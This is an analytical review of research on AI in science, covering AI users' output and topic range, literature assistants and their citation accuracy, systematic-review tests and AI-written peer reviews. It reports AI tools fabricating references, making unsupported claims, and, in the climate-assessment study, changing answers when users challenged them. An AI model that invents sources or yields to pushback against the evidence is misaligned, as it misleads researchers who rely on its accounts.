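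They trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI from their titles and abstracts, and experts who labelled a sample of papers largely agreed with it. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. The most common methods in these papers include neural networks for images and older techniques such as principal component analysis, which many scientists would call ordinary statistics. Most of the evidence therefore concerns software from before ChatGPT.

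Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. AI users also became leaders of research projects after 7.33 years instead of 8.70, where a scientist counts as a leader from the first paper on which they are the last author.

These comparisons have the same problem as the LLM studies, because a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing a single paper that uses it. If a random 0.75% of papers used AI, someone with five papers would have about a 4% chance of counting as a user, and someone with 50 papers a 31% chance. Prolific scientists would be overrepresented in the AI group even if AI didn't help them.

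Hao and colleagues tested for selection in the supplement to their 2024 preprint of the same title. They matched 11,019 scientists who started using AI in the third year of their careers with people who had similar records over the first three years but never used it. The match on citations left 1,926 people in the comparison group. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24.45% more citations a year. In a separate match on early output, they published 9.61% more papers, compared with a threefold difference before matching.

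Hao and colleagues conclude that AI itself contributed to the remaining advantage. It may have, but the matching can't rule out other causes. The comparison group is researchers who never published a paper with AI, and those who publish little later in their careers are more likely to be in it. The matched researchers may also differ in their topics, funding or interest in new methods. In the published paper, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully identify a causal link.

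The earlier move to leadership is also hard to interpret. AI papers have smaller teams, averaging 5.57 authors compared with 6.90 for other papers, and most of the difference is in junior scientists, who average 1.99 per AI paper and 2.89 per other paper. In a smaller team, each member has a better chance of being the last author. AI users also tend to have started their careers more recently, so the records do not yet include some of their slower moves to leadership, such as that of someone who began in 2016 and will take 15 years to lead a project.

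The smaller number of junior scientists on AI projects may matter more than their faster promotions. If teams recruit fewer of them, some people who would have joined a project never appear in the data. But the figures only compare AI papers with other papers, so they can't show whether any team cut a position because of AI.

### Measuring the range of topics

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics a set of papers covers by using a language model trained on scientific papers to convert each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space. The model tends to place papers on similar subjects close together. For each discipline, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, found the centre of each set, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers.

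A single unusual paper can change this measure a lot. If five papers lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, their centre is at 4 and the farthest is 10 away. Moving the last paper from 14 to 9 shifts the centre to 3 and cuts the distance to 6. Repeated sampling makes the average steadier. AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which reflects how evenly papers are spread over topics. They covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields, and the pattern held among papers published since ChatGPT's release.

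The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and an equal number of other papers. It does not measure a change in science as a whole, although the paper's abstract describes it as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so a narrow cluster of AI papers could grow without any other topic losing attention. Papers that share any single method, such as electron microscopy, would probably also cover a narrower range of topics than a random selection from the same field.

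Whether science as a whole is narrowing depends on whether scientists leave other topics in order to use AI. The best clue is where AI papers concentrate. In the preprint's supplement, topics whose papers mentioned data more often had a larger share of AI papers. The correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.36 up to 2022 and 0.43 since then. The share of AI papers was almost unrelated to a topic's earlier citations or to how strongly funders favoured AI research on it. AI may be drawing researchers towards questions with plenty of data, but the same pattern would appear if AI only added papers on those questions. Following individual scientists' topics before and after they start using AI could separate the two explanations, if the analysis avoided the flaw that Renault and colleagues found in how the starting date is chosen.

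Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper are 22% less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They measured this as the share of possible citation links between the citing papers that actually exist. Later papers in a new field tend to build on each other, but those that follow an AI paper more often cite the original and not each other, so several groups may do similar work without knowing about each other. The papers citing a given AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics (3.46%) than those citing a non-AI paper. Individual AI papers are therefore useful across more subjects, even though AI papers as a group are closer together in topic.

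None of this shows how LLMs affect the range of research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that LLM adopters cite more books and slightly newer, less-cited work, which suggests wider reading. This need not conflict with the earlier result, because the two concern different uses of AI.

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) reached similar conclusions about AI methods in *When AI Meets Science*, but identified those methods differently. They had an LLM read the abstracts of 227 million works from 1960 to 2024, pick out the sentences about methods, and decide whether the research used AI or merely discussed it. Research that used AI was concentrated in fewer topics and received more citations. Both this study and Hao and colleagues' used the OpenAlex database, so any gaps in it would affect both.

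Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that journals retract a higher share of AI-based research than of other research, and they call the extra citations unwarranted. In several fields of physical science and engineering, including computer science, the retraction rates were similar. Widely cited papers attract more scrutiny, which could account for some of the retractions, but scrutiny should have raised the rate in these fields too. Referees there are more familiar with AI methods, so they may be better at spotting misuse before publication.

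## How AI tools change what researchers find and read

AI tools now influence which papers researchers cite and which they never come across, although a publication record lists only the cited ones. In Elsevier's survey, more AI users relied on the tools to find and summarise studies than to write papers. A literature assistant also affects whether its users open the papers it shows them, because a summary with citations can make the originals seem unnecessary.

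### From a question to a cited answer

Many assistants run on proprietary software. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes each step of one whose code anyone can inspect. Most of the team works at the University of Washington or the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit.

A doctoral student might ask OpenScholar why some bacteria survive an antibiotic that kills their genetically identical neighbours. OpenScholar looks for relevant papers in three ways. First, it searches a collection of 45 million open-access papers. Its developers split these into 250-word passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. OpenScholar converts the question in the same way and retrieves the 100 closest passages. Second, an LLM turns the question into keywords, and OpenScholar looks these up in the search engine Semantic Scholar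 and takes the ten most cited papers for each keyword. Third, a web search restricted to academic sites adds up to ten more results.

A relevant paper can drop out at this stage for reasons unrelated to its quality. The store contains no paywalled text, and the system gets only the abstract of any paywalled paper it finds through the web search. Biologists call the surviving bacteria "persisters", but a paper that uses another name for them may look less similar to the question. A paper from last month has had no time to collect citations, so it will rarely be among the ten most cited.

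Next, another model reads the question alongside each passage and scores the passage's relevance. OpenScholar also factors citation counts into the score and keeps at most three passages from any paper. For questions that need several papers, it uses ten passages to write the answer. That is about 2,500 words, well under the length of a typical article, so a caveat in a paper's discussion section will not reach the answer unless it is in one of those passages.

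An LLM then drafts an answer with numbered citations to the passages. It writes up to three comments on its own draft, searches again if a comment points out a gap, and revises. Finally, it adds citations to any claims that need them but lack them. Adding a citation to a finished sentence is risky because a passage on the right subject may support only part of it.

### Test results and expert preferences

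Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on 100 questions in computer science. Experts listed what a good answer to each question should contain, and an LLM graded the answers against those lists. A separate citation score combines the share of claims that have a supporting citation with the share of citations that support their claim. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| System | Correctness | Citations |
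|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| PaperQA2, another literature assistant | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| OpenScholar with its own small model | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |

Search made the biggest difference to citations. Without it, 79% of the computer science papers and 95% of the biomedical papers that GPT-4o cited did not exist. Among the systems that did search, the one that scored highest for correctness had the weakest citations. Longer answers and background material also raise the correctness score, and LLMs supply both easily. PaperQA2 may have been at a disadvantage because Asai and colleagues ran it without access to licensed papers.

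Removing the step that ranks passages by relevance cut the small-model version's citation score from 47.9 to 28.2. Removing the self-criticism made little difference to the small model but cut the GPT-4o version's score from 39.5 to 31.0.

In a further test, scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with ones that other experts had written in about an hour each. They preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o on 70% of the questions and the human answer on 23%. The AI answers were 2.4 times as long, but when Asai and colleagues cut them to about the human length, experts still preferred them or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% before.

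The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to open many of the cited papers. In a sample of their written explanations, 29% mentioned how much an answer covered and 9% mentioned its citations. A reader can prefer an answer whose citations don't support it, and a survey of such tests, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), lists expert preference and citation correctness as separate results.

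### Errors that build up between steps

Newer "deep research" systems use several AI agents to run many searches and write a long report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three such systems at the top of a leaderboard for open-source tools in May 2026. They compared a sample of each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, so that inherited errors were not counted against it. They counted unsupported claims, missing or incomplete citations, and reliance on uncited material as errors.

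| System | Extracts or summaries of one document | Research notes | Final assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 3.8% | 70.8% | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | 0.9% to 6.4% | 46.6% | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 14.9% | 50.0% | 92.5% |

The agents handled a single document well but made far more mistakes when they combined several. In AI-Q, extracts from one page were nearly always sound, but 62% of the sentences in summaries of all the pages a search returned contained mistakes. The choice of model also mattered. TrajectoryKit used a small open model throughout, while MS-Agent used GPT-5 for the final assembly and cheaper versions of GPT-5 for earlier steps.

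About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's finished reports arose at the last stage. Roughly 31% of those were unsupported claims, and the rest were faulty citations for supported claims. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the last agent the original extracts instead of the notes and told it not to use uncited information, the share of supported claims rose by about five percentage points.

An LLM labelled the errors, and its labels matched human judgement on 76% of 50 test sentences. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that such automatic checkers disagree, so error rates from different studies are not comparable. If a checker misses a fifth of unsupported citations and wrongly rejects 15% of good ones, it will report an error rate of 21.5% for a system whose true rate is 10%. A stricter or more lenient checker would give a different rate for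 the same reports.

### Famous papers and forgotten ones

The best evidence on what AI search leads people to read comes from arXiv's records of 246 million views and downloads. Microsoft added an AI chatbot, Bing Chat, to Bing in February 2023. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi and colleagues compared how reading then changed among people who reached arXiv through Bing and among those who came through Google. Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate. The papers they opened were about two months newer at the median and had fewer citations.

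This design avoids the problem Renault and colleagues found with first flagged papers in the estimates of output, because Microsoft, rather than the researchers, set the date. But the chatbot may have attracted new people with different interests to Bing, and the records don't separate visits through the chatbot from those through ordinary Bing results.

The references in LLM adopters' own papers shifted the same way. Adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, although the effect was unclear on SSRN, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer. This analysis does date adoption from the first flagged paper, which should distort an average, such as the age of references, less than it distorts a count of papers. But people who take up LLMs may already have had different reading habits.

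Audits of the models themselves suggest the opposite. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 published papers and asked it to suggest references without searching. They could match only about 43% of its 274,951 suggestions to real works. About 90% of the matched references were among the most cited 10% in their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the share among the papers' own references.

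Later models also favor highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models, including GPT-5 mini. The median real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, in fields where the median paper has 50 to 100. The models that invented the most references showed the weakest preference for highly cited papers. A model that names only papers discussed often in its training data will rarely invent one, but it will also rarely name an obscure one.

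Comparing AI citations with the field median overstates this bias, because human authors also cite well-known work, so it is fairer to compare them with the authors' own choices. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed sentences with citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, fill the gaps. The papers the models chose were older and had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the authors chose.

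These findings can be consistent with the arXiv records for two reasons. First, GPT-4o worked from memory, which favours papers that many other texts discuss, while Bing Chat could search and so find very recent papers and individual book chapters. Second, the audits compare LLMs with authors, who know their subject, while the arXiv study compares Bing with Google. An AI search tool could lead people to more obscure work than Google does and still favour famous papers more than a specialist would. The two sets of findings agree on books, since GPT-4o's real references also included a larger share of books than the authors' did.

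AI tools still favor famous papers even when they search the literature. OpenScholar uses citation counts at two steps. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examined reports from Asta, a newer assistant from the Allen Institute, on ten questions about science studies. The reports typically cited 20 to 40 works, heavily concentrated in certain journals. Asta searches through Semantic Scholar, so it has the same gaps as that database and the same emphasis on highly cited papers.

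### When every assistant picks the same papers

A tool could also narrow what researchers read without favouring famous work. Suppose ten researchers each read the same classic, which has 5,000 citations, and two papers that no one else in the group reads, with 100 citations each. Each researcher's three papers average about 1,730 citations, and together the ten read 21 different papers. If an assistant instead sends all ten to the same three papers with 100 citations each, the average falls to 100, but the group reads only three different papers.

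In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of convergence. They collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training small AI models to imitate larger ones. For each task, they gave a model 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and had it write a short article citing at most ten. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the author names, shuffled the years, and hid the citation counts and journals.

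Eleven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, were each compared with random choice. Each model gave between 23.3% and 30.2% of its citations to the 12 papers it cited most, which were a tenth of the papers. If a model had chosen at random, its top 12 would have received 15.6%, which is more than a tenth because some papers would be chosen more often by chance. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper came up about 30 times. With random choice, a paper with a one-in-three chance of being cited each time would go uncited 30 times in a row about once in 190,000 cases.

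The models largely favoured the same papers, even when they came from different companies. Even the best possible mixture of their choices left 55% of the excess concentration, so asking a second chatbot for more references is only a partial remedy. Eight experts who chose from the same lists showed no such shared preference, but one person completed 41 of the 53 expert tasks, which weakens the comparison. The concentration disappeared when Alemohammad and colleagues removed the limit of ten references, because the models then cited most of the papers they were given. It therefore matters most in short reviews and answers.

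More encouragingly, Liu and colleagues found that LLMs choose more distant authors in the co-author network than human authors do. Humans often cite people close to them, especially to support a point. A good paper by a stranger, if it is already well known, may therefore have a better chance of being cited by an LLM than by a scientist who mostly knows her colleagues' work.

### Lost criticism and lost caveats

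Authors sometimes cite a paper to disagree with it. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 19% of human citation sentences disputed the cited work or contrasted it with the authors' own, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' sentences. When the human sentence was critical, the model's replacement endorsed the cited work in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. The reverse happened in only 3.6% to 7.6%. The models saw only the neighbouring sentences and details such as the paper's title, so they often could not have known that the authors disagreed with the cited work. Even so, an author who used such an endorsement without checking it would appear to agree with work they dispute.

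Summaries can also make findings sound broader than they are. If a trial finds that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 middle-aged men, the summary "the drug lowers blood pressure" omits the sample and changes the past tense to the present. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs, including ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original texts. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for LLMs as for human writers. If 10% of human summaries overgeneralised, about 35% of LLM summaries would. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all the models tested predate GPT-5.

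Even bibliographic details need checking. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash got 80% to 89% of fields, such as year or volume, right in reference entries, but only 46% to 54% of entries were right in every field. Most errors were omissions, which cause less trouble than the fabricated references now appearing in published papers.

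Retractions are another risk for assistants that rely on a stored collection. OpenScholar's public store holds papers up to October 2024. If a journal later retracts one of them, the stored copy will carry no warning unless somebody updates it, and the assistant could cite the paper as sound evidence.

### Systematic reviews

A systematic review synthesizes all the studies on a question, which reviewers find and screen by a stated procedure. Doctors and policymakers rely on these reviews because they are supposed to be complete, so a missed study matters more than it would in an ordinary search.

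Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AI to repeat a literature review that people had already completed (*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*). Schultz had led a search that found 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern that brings severe thunderstorms to western Europe. In July and August 2026, the team instructed five AI tools to find the same literature. Two of the tools, Codex and Claude Code, are programming agents that can also operate a browser, and they searched again with a university library login.

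| Tool | Model | Found, of 102 | Found with library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | not tested |

Codex found nearly three times as many articles as Claude Code without the login but only three more than Claude Code with it, so most of the gap came from access. Even with the login, each agent missed about a fifth of the literature. The tools together found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Gemini's total may be too low because it reported 35 articles but named only 16.

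Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM, which answers only from documents that a user uploads. In the human review, 18 articles discussed the plume in depth and 84 only mentioned it. All three tools recognised the 18, but they classed between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. The best tool classified 67% of the articles correctly. Labelling every article a passing mention would have been correct for 82%, but would have missed all 18 in-depth articles. A review that relied on the tools' labels would greatly overstate the amount of research on the plume.

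The tools were much better at copying. All the quotations from Codex and Claude Code matched the articles word for word, but NotebookLM altered seven of its 101. Quotations are also easy to check, because a short program can search for each one on the page the tool names.

Finally, each tool wrote a synthesis, and two experts, one of them Schultz, scored the results without knowing which tool had written which. Schultz gave Claude Code's synthesis an average of 4.3 out of 5, while the other expert gave it 2.8. But both rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight, perhaps partly because the instructions penalised unsupported statements and did not reward interpretation. The instructions also forbade the tools to describe anything as a consensus without evidence, yet one tool's synthesis included the phrase "absolute consensus".

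A synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but the original definition describes it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tool had accurately repeated a mistake from the literature, so no check of citations against sources would have caught it, and it took a specialist to notice.

This covered only one weather pattern and one exact phrase, and there are now newer versions of the models. Evidence from health research is also mixed. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies of LLMs in systematic reviews, whose authors rated LLM use as promising in 54%, neutral in 24% and not promising in 22%. LLMs seem to do best at pulling specified facts out of papers. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* cites several comparisons in which they were nearly as accurate as human reviewers at this,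 and notes that they struggle with tasks that need deep knowledge of the field.

Some tools for systematic reviews make a person approve each stage. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people, mostly software engineering students and researchers, try a tool of this kind based on GPT-4o for about 15 minutes. Users had to approve the search, the choice of papers and the final report. Even so, 35% of participants reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked, and those who trusted them more tended to expect larger time savings. The survey measured opinions and did not record whether people checked anything, but a compulsory approval step offers little protection if users approve without checking.

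### A climate assessment with an AI assistant

Some scientific questions have no quick test. For example, no experiment can show whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries heat north through the Atlantic, is close to collapse. Scientists have to weigh conflicting observations, climate models and records of past climates. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists did this over five weeks in late 2025 with an assistant based on Google's Gemini. Several had led reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or similar bodies, but only a minority had published on the circulation.

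The assistant drafted an outline, which the scientists revised. It then drafted each section, drawing on about 1,660 papers that the team had collected. Groups of scientists rewrote the sections. The report went through 104 versions and grew to about 8,000 words. The scientists kept most of the assistant's content, but they contributed 58.3% of the final text. The assistant's section drafts cited 26 papers in total, and the scientists' versions cited 79.

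The work took about 46.5 hours of the scientists' time, and participants estimated that it would normally have taken 100 to 200, which implies that the assistant made them 2.1 to 4.3 times as fast. Yet 38% of survey respondents put the speed-up at seven times or more, so the participants' estimates don't agree. There was no comparison group, and the recorded time covers only work inside the tool, not any reading elsewhere. It comes to about 35 minutes for each of the 79 papers, including writing and revision, so the scientists must have relied heavily on what they already knew or on summaries. The participants are co-authors of the study, along with Google DeepMind staff.

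Buck and colleagues report that the assistant had trouble combining numerical results, missed caveats, mixed up reference numbers and tended to change its answers when users challenged them. The scientists caught such errors because they knew the field. They describe the AI drafts as good general summaries that needed expert work to become a rigorous assessment. Experts in the Spanish plume test similarly found the AI syntheses accurate but thin.

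### Languages and paywalls

LLMs can read papers in many languages, and *Automating the practice of science* argues that this could help counter the dominance of Western perspectives in the literature. This is plausible, but a tool can only translate the papers its search finds. If a database has poor coverage of Brazilian or Indonesian journals, an assistant that reads Portuguese and Indonesian well will still miss many of their papers.

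Paywalls have a more measurable effect. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes an AI research system that reads only open-access work and warns that such systems may miss about half of the relevant literature. More than 80% of papers in astronomy are open access, compared with 50% to 55% in biomedicine and under 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering, so the same assistant could be much more useful to an astronomer than to a pharmacist. In the audit of ten models' references, 77% to 92% of the works that existed were open access, so authors who can't pay to make their papers free may lose readers.

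The Spanish plume test suggests that AI assistants could widen the gap between rich and poor institutions. A researcher with a good library could have Codex search almost twice as much of the relevant literature as a colleague without one, even though both paid the same for the software.

Publishers' licences to AI developers, such as Wiley's, could also divide researchers by which assistant they use. If only one company has bought access to a publisher's journals, only its assistant will be able to search their full text. A scientist's choice of assistant would then affect which studies she finds, and she might never know what she had missed. A licence that covered any assistant a subscriber chose would avoid this, and universities would not have to pay twice for the same papers.

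### Automated readers and missing visitors

A paper that is free for people to read may still be closed to software. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's requests, so Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles without the library login. Codex got through and found eight. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a test meant to keep out automated users.

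One reason for these barriers is the traffic that AI tools create. A person who wants three papers requests about three pages, but Gemini screened 277 records for one search in the Spanish plume test. If 1,000 researchers a day ran such a search and each record meant one request, websites would serve 277,000 pages a day. An open repository that charges neither authors nor readers would get no extra income to pay for that. If it blocks the traffic, it protects its service for people, but its papers disappear from the assistants' answers. A shared collection such as OpenScholar's avoids repeated downloads because its makers need to fetch each paper only once, but they have to keep it up to date.

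People may also visit the original sources less. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) tracked the web browsing of 2,041 households that started using LLMs between December 2022 and December 2023, comparing earlier adopters with later ones. From about 20 weeks after adoption, people made over 20% fewer searches on traditional search engines. Visits to smaller websites fell, while the most popular sites were unaffected. Education sites and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, lost visits, but Wikipedia did not.

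The study covers ordinary web use, not scholarly journals, and almost no chatbots linked to sources at the time. Bing Chat did, and Bing users then opened a wider range of work on arXiv, so an assistant that makes a paper easy to reach does not necessarily reduce its readership. Padilla and colleagues still expect the losses to continue or grow, because newer assistants answer more questions directly and typically link to only a few sites.

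Scholarly publishers could lose visits in the same way. If an assistant reads an article once and summarises it for 50 scientists, the journal may record one download or none. A library that relies on download counts to decide which subscriptions to renew could then cancel a small specialist journal whose articles its researchers use every week.

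## Peer review: AI-written reports, reviewer supply and trials of machine review

Journals are finding it harder to recruit referees. Achim cites industry data from Silverchair, a publishing-technology company, in which researchers accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. An editor who wants two referees now has to invite about nine people instead of five. Researchers may still be refereeing about as much in total, because the number of invitations more than doubled over the eight years the data cover while the acceptance rate roughly halved. Achim also cites Fox and colleagues, who found that the share of invitations leading to a completed review at six ecology and evolution journals had already fallen from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

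A level supply of reviews is a problem because submissions keep growing. Elsevier received about 3.5 million articles in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). Conferences have coped partly by drafting authors as reviewers. ICML requires qualified authors to review, and AAAI, another AI conference, nearly tripled its committee in a year to more than 28,000 people (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). The added reviewers are not necessarily experienced. For *Beyond Detection* (2026), Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues interviewed 14 people who oversee reviewing at AI and human-computer interaction conferences. One described committee members with 8 to 15 papers each for a single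 conference, and another thought that relying on students had led to more weak reviews.

AI-written papers may shrink the supply of reviewers further. Signatories of the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to referee papers whose prose seems mostly AI-generated. Their reason is that a referee normally assumes the authors chose each claim deliberately and can defend it, and AI prose weakens that assumption. They don't claim that such papers are bad. If many referees declined such papers, authors who use an LLM only to correct their English would also struggle to find reviewers, since their text can look much the same.

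### AI-written reviews at ICLR

Referees can use LLMs to write their reviews, and because ICLR publishes its reviews, outsiders can look for signs of this. In November 2025 the AI-detection company Pangram analysed the reviews for the 2026 conference, which numbered 75,800 according to Naddaf in *Nature*. Emi (2025) reports in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that the company's software classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

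Pangram sells this software, and Emi's post urges conferences to use AI detection, so a control test matters. Emi ran the same detector on reviews for the 2022 conference, which referees wrote before ChatGPT existed. It wrongly found light AI editing in about one review in 1,000 and heavy editing in about one in 10,000, and it classed none as fully AI-generated. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would account for only about 76 of the 15,899 reviews, so mislabelled human text can't explain the result.

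The 2022 reviews can't show how well the software separates a generated review from a polished one, because nobody was polishing reviews with an LLM then. ICLR allowed referees to use LLMs for grammar and spelling, and detectors often mistake polished text for generated text, so some of the 21% may be reviews that give a referee's own opinion in an LLM's words. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a blog post, notes that the detector also seems to have missed some clearly generated reviews.

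An independent study produced a similar estimate. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and on LLM imitations of them. It flagged 2 of 1,937 ICLR reviews from 2022, none of 1,887 from 2023, 7% from 2024 and 20% from 2025. Pangram used a different detector on the following year's reviews, so comparing the two estimates can't show whether the share is still rising. All the imitations came from one LLM, and the detector may miss reviews written by others.

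Some of the reviews were plainly wrong. One complained of too much empty space in a paper, probably because the LLM could not see the figures. Another criticised a paper for lacking information that it did contain, and the authors withdrew the paper.

Emi also found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and concluded that referees were handing over their judgement as well as their writing. That is possible, but lenient or hurried referees may also be more likely to use LLMs, and earlier analyses of ICLR reviews had found that AI-generated ones were harsher. A correlation between AI text and scores, in either direction, can't show whether referees are handing over their judgement.

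### What enforcement caught

ICLR responded that anyone who used an LLM had to disclose it and take responsibility for the result. It planned to use detectors only to flag suspicious reviews, and to rely on area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise referees, to identify the bad ones. Referees who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. In its later retrospective, ICLR reported 779 desk rejections among 19,525 valid submissions. That total covers all procedural and content violations, so it doesn't show how many people were punished for AI reviews.

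For 2026, ICML banned some referees from using LLMs at all. To enforce the ban, its organisers hid a marker in each paper those referees received. The marker left a recognisable trace in any text an LLM produced from the file, and people checked every match. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 of their authors had broken the rules as referees. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false match among some 53,000 reviews at about one in 10,000.

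The method produced strong evidence, but only against a small minority of offenders. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, whereas 22.5% of the referees under the ban who answered an anonymous survey admitted using an LLM. The survey excluded referees who had already been caught. The method would not detect a referee who retyped a few paragraphs into a chatbot or only had it polish a finished review.

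### A journal's own files

Most journals keep their reviews and rejected papers confidential, but Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, had access to the files of *Organization Science*, a management journal they help to edit. They ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the abstracts of 6,957 first submissions and on 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. The journal received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years. The number of abstracts with little or no AI text fell, so abstracts with more AI text account for the whole increase. This doesn't prove that AI caused the growth, because authors who would have submitted anyway may have switched to writing with an LLM.

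| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The last column exaggerates the difference. Nearly a third of the most AI-written papers that went to referees had received neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, compared with 6% in the top row. This is probably because many of the most AI-written papers were recent. Among papers with a decision, 15% of the most AI-written and 23% of the least AI-written received an invitation to revise. Editors had already done most of the sorting by rejecting papers without review.

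When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI text and rejection was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the people who rely most on LLMs tend to submit weaker papers, and that editors probably weren't reacting to the AI prose itself. Teams based entirely in non-English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate about 32 points higher than other teams with similar AI scores and readability, and using AI text did not narrow the gap.

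More than 30% of recent reviews at the journal contained some AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each referee's usual habits. Reviews with more AI text focused more on theory and less on data, and they were about as long but much harder to read. The reduced focus on data is worrying because data errors are hard for later readers to spot.

AI reviews had no clear effect on the journal's decisions. Replacing entirely human reviews with entirely AI ones was associated with a 3-point rise in the rejection rate, but the uncertainty range is roughly a 9-point fall to a 15-point rise. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably ignored the AI reviews and relied on the other referees or their own judgment, which takes time. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, and some deputies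 still handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

### Randomised trials of help for referees

ICLR tested an LLM-based agent during reviewing for its 2025 conference, which had 11,603 submissions. The agent commented on referees' reviews and left judgement of the papers to the referees. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes the design. The organisers chose reviews at random, and about an hour after a referee posted one of them, the agent privately suggested ways to make it more specific and useful. For some papers, no review received suggestions. Referees could ignore the suggestions, and the agent could not change a review itself.

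In one trial, more than 20,000 reviews received AI feedback, and 27% of the referees who got it revised their reviews, adding about 80 words on average. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that comparing referees who were sent feedback with those who weren't understates its effect on those who used it, because most ignored it. A more informative review can still be wrong, and making a mistaken criticism more specific may lead authors to change something that didn't need fixing. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed referees from the trial for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*. Kim and colleagues describe the main tension as between saving time and concerns about fairness and accountability.

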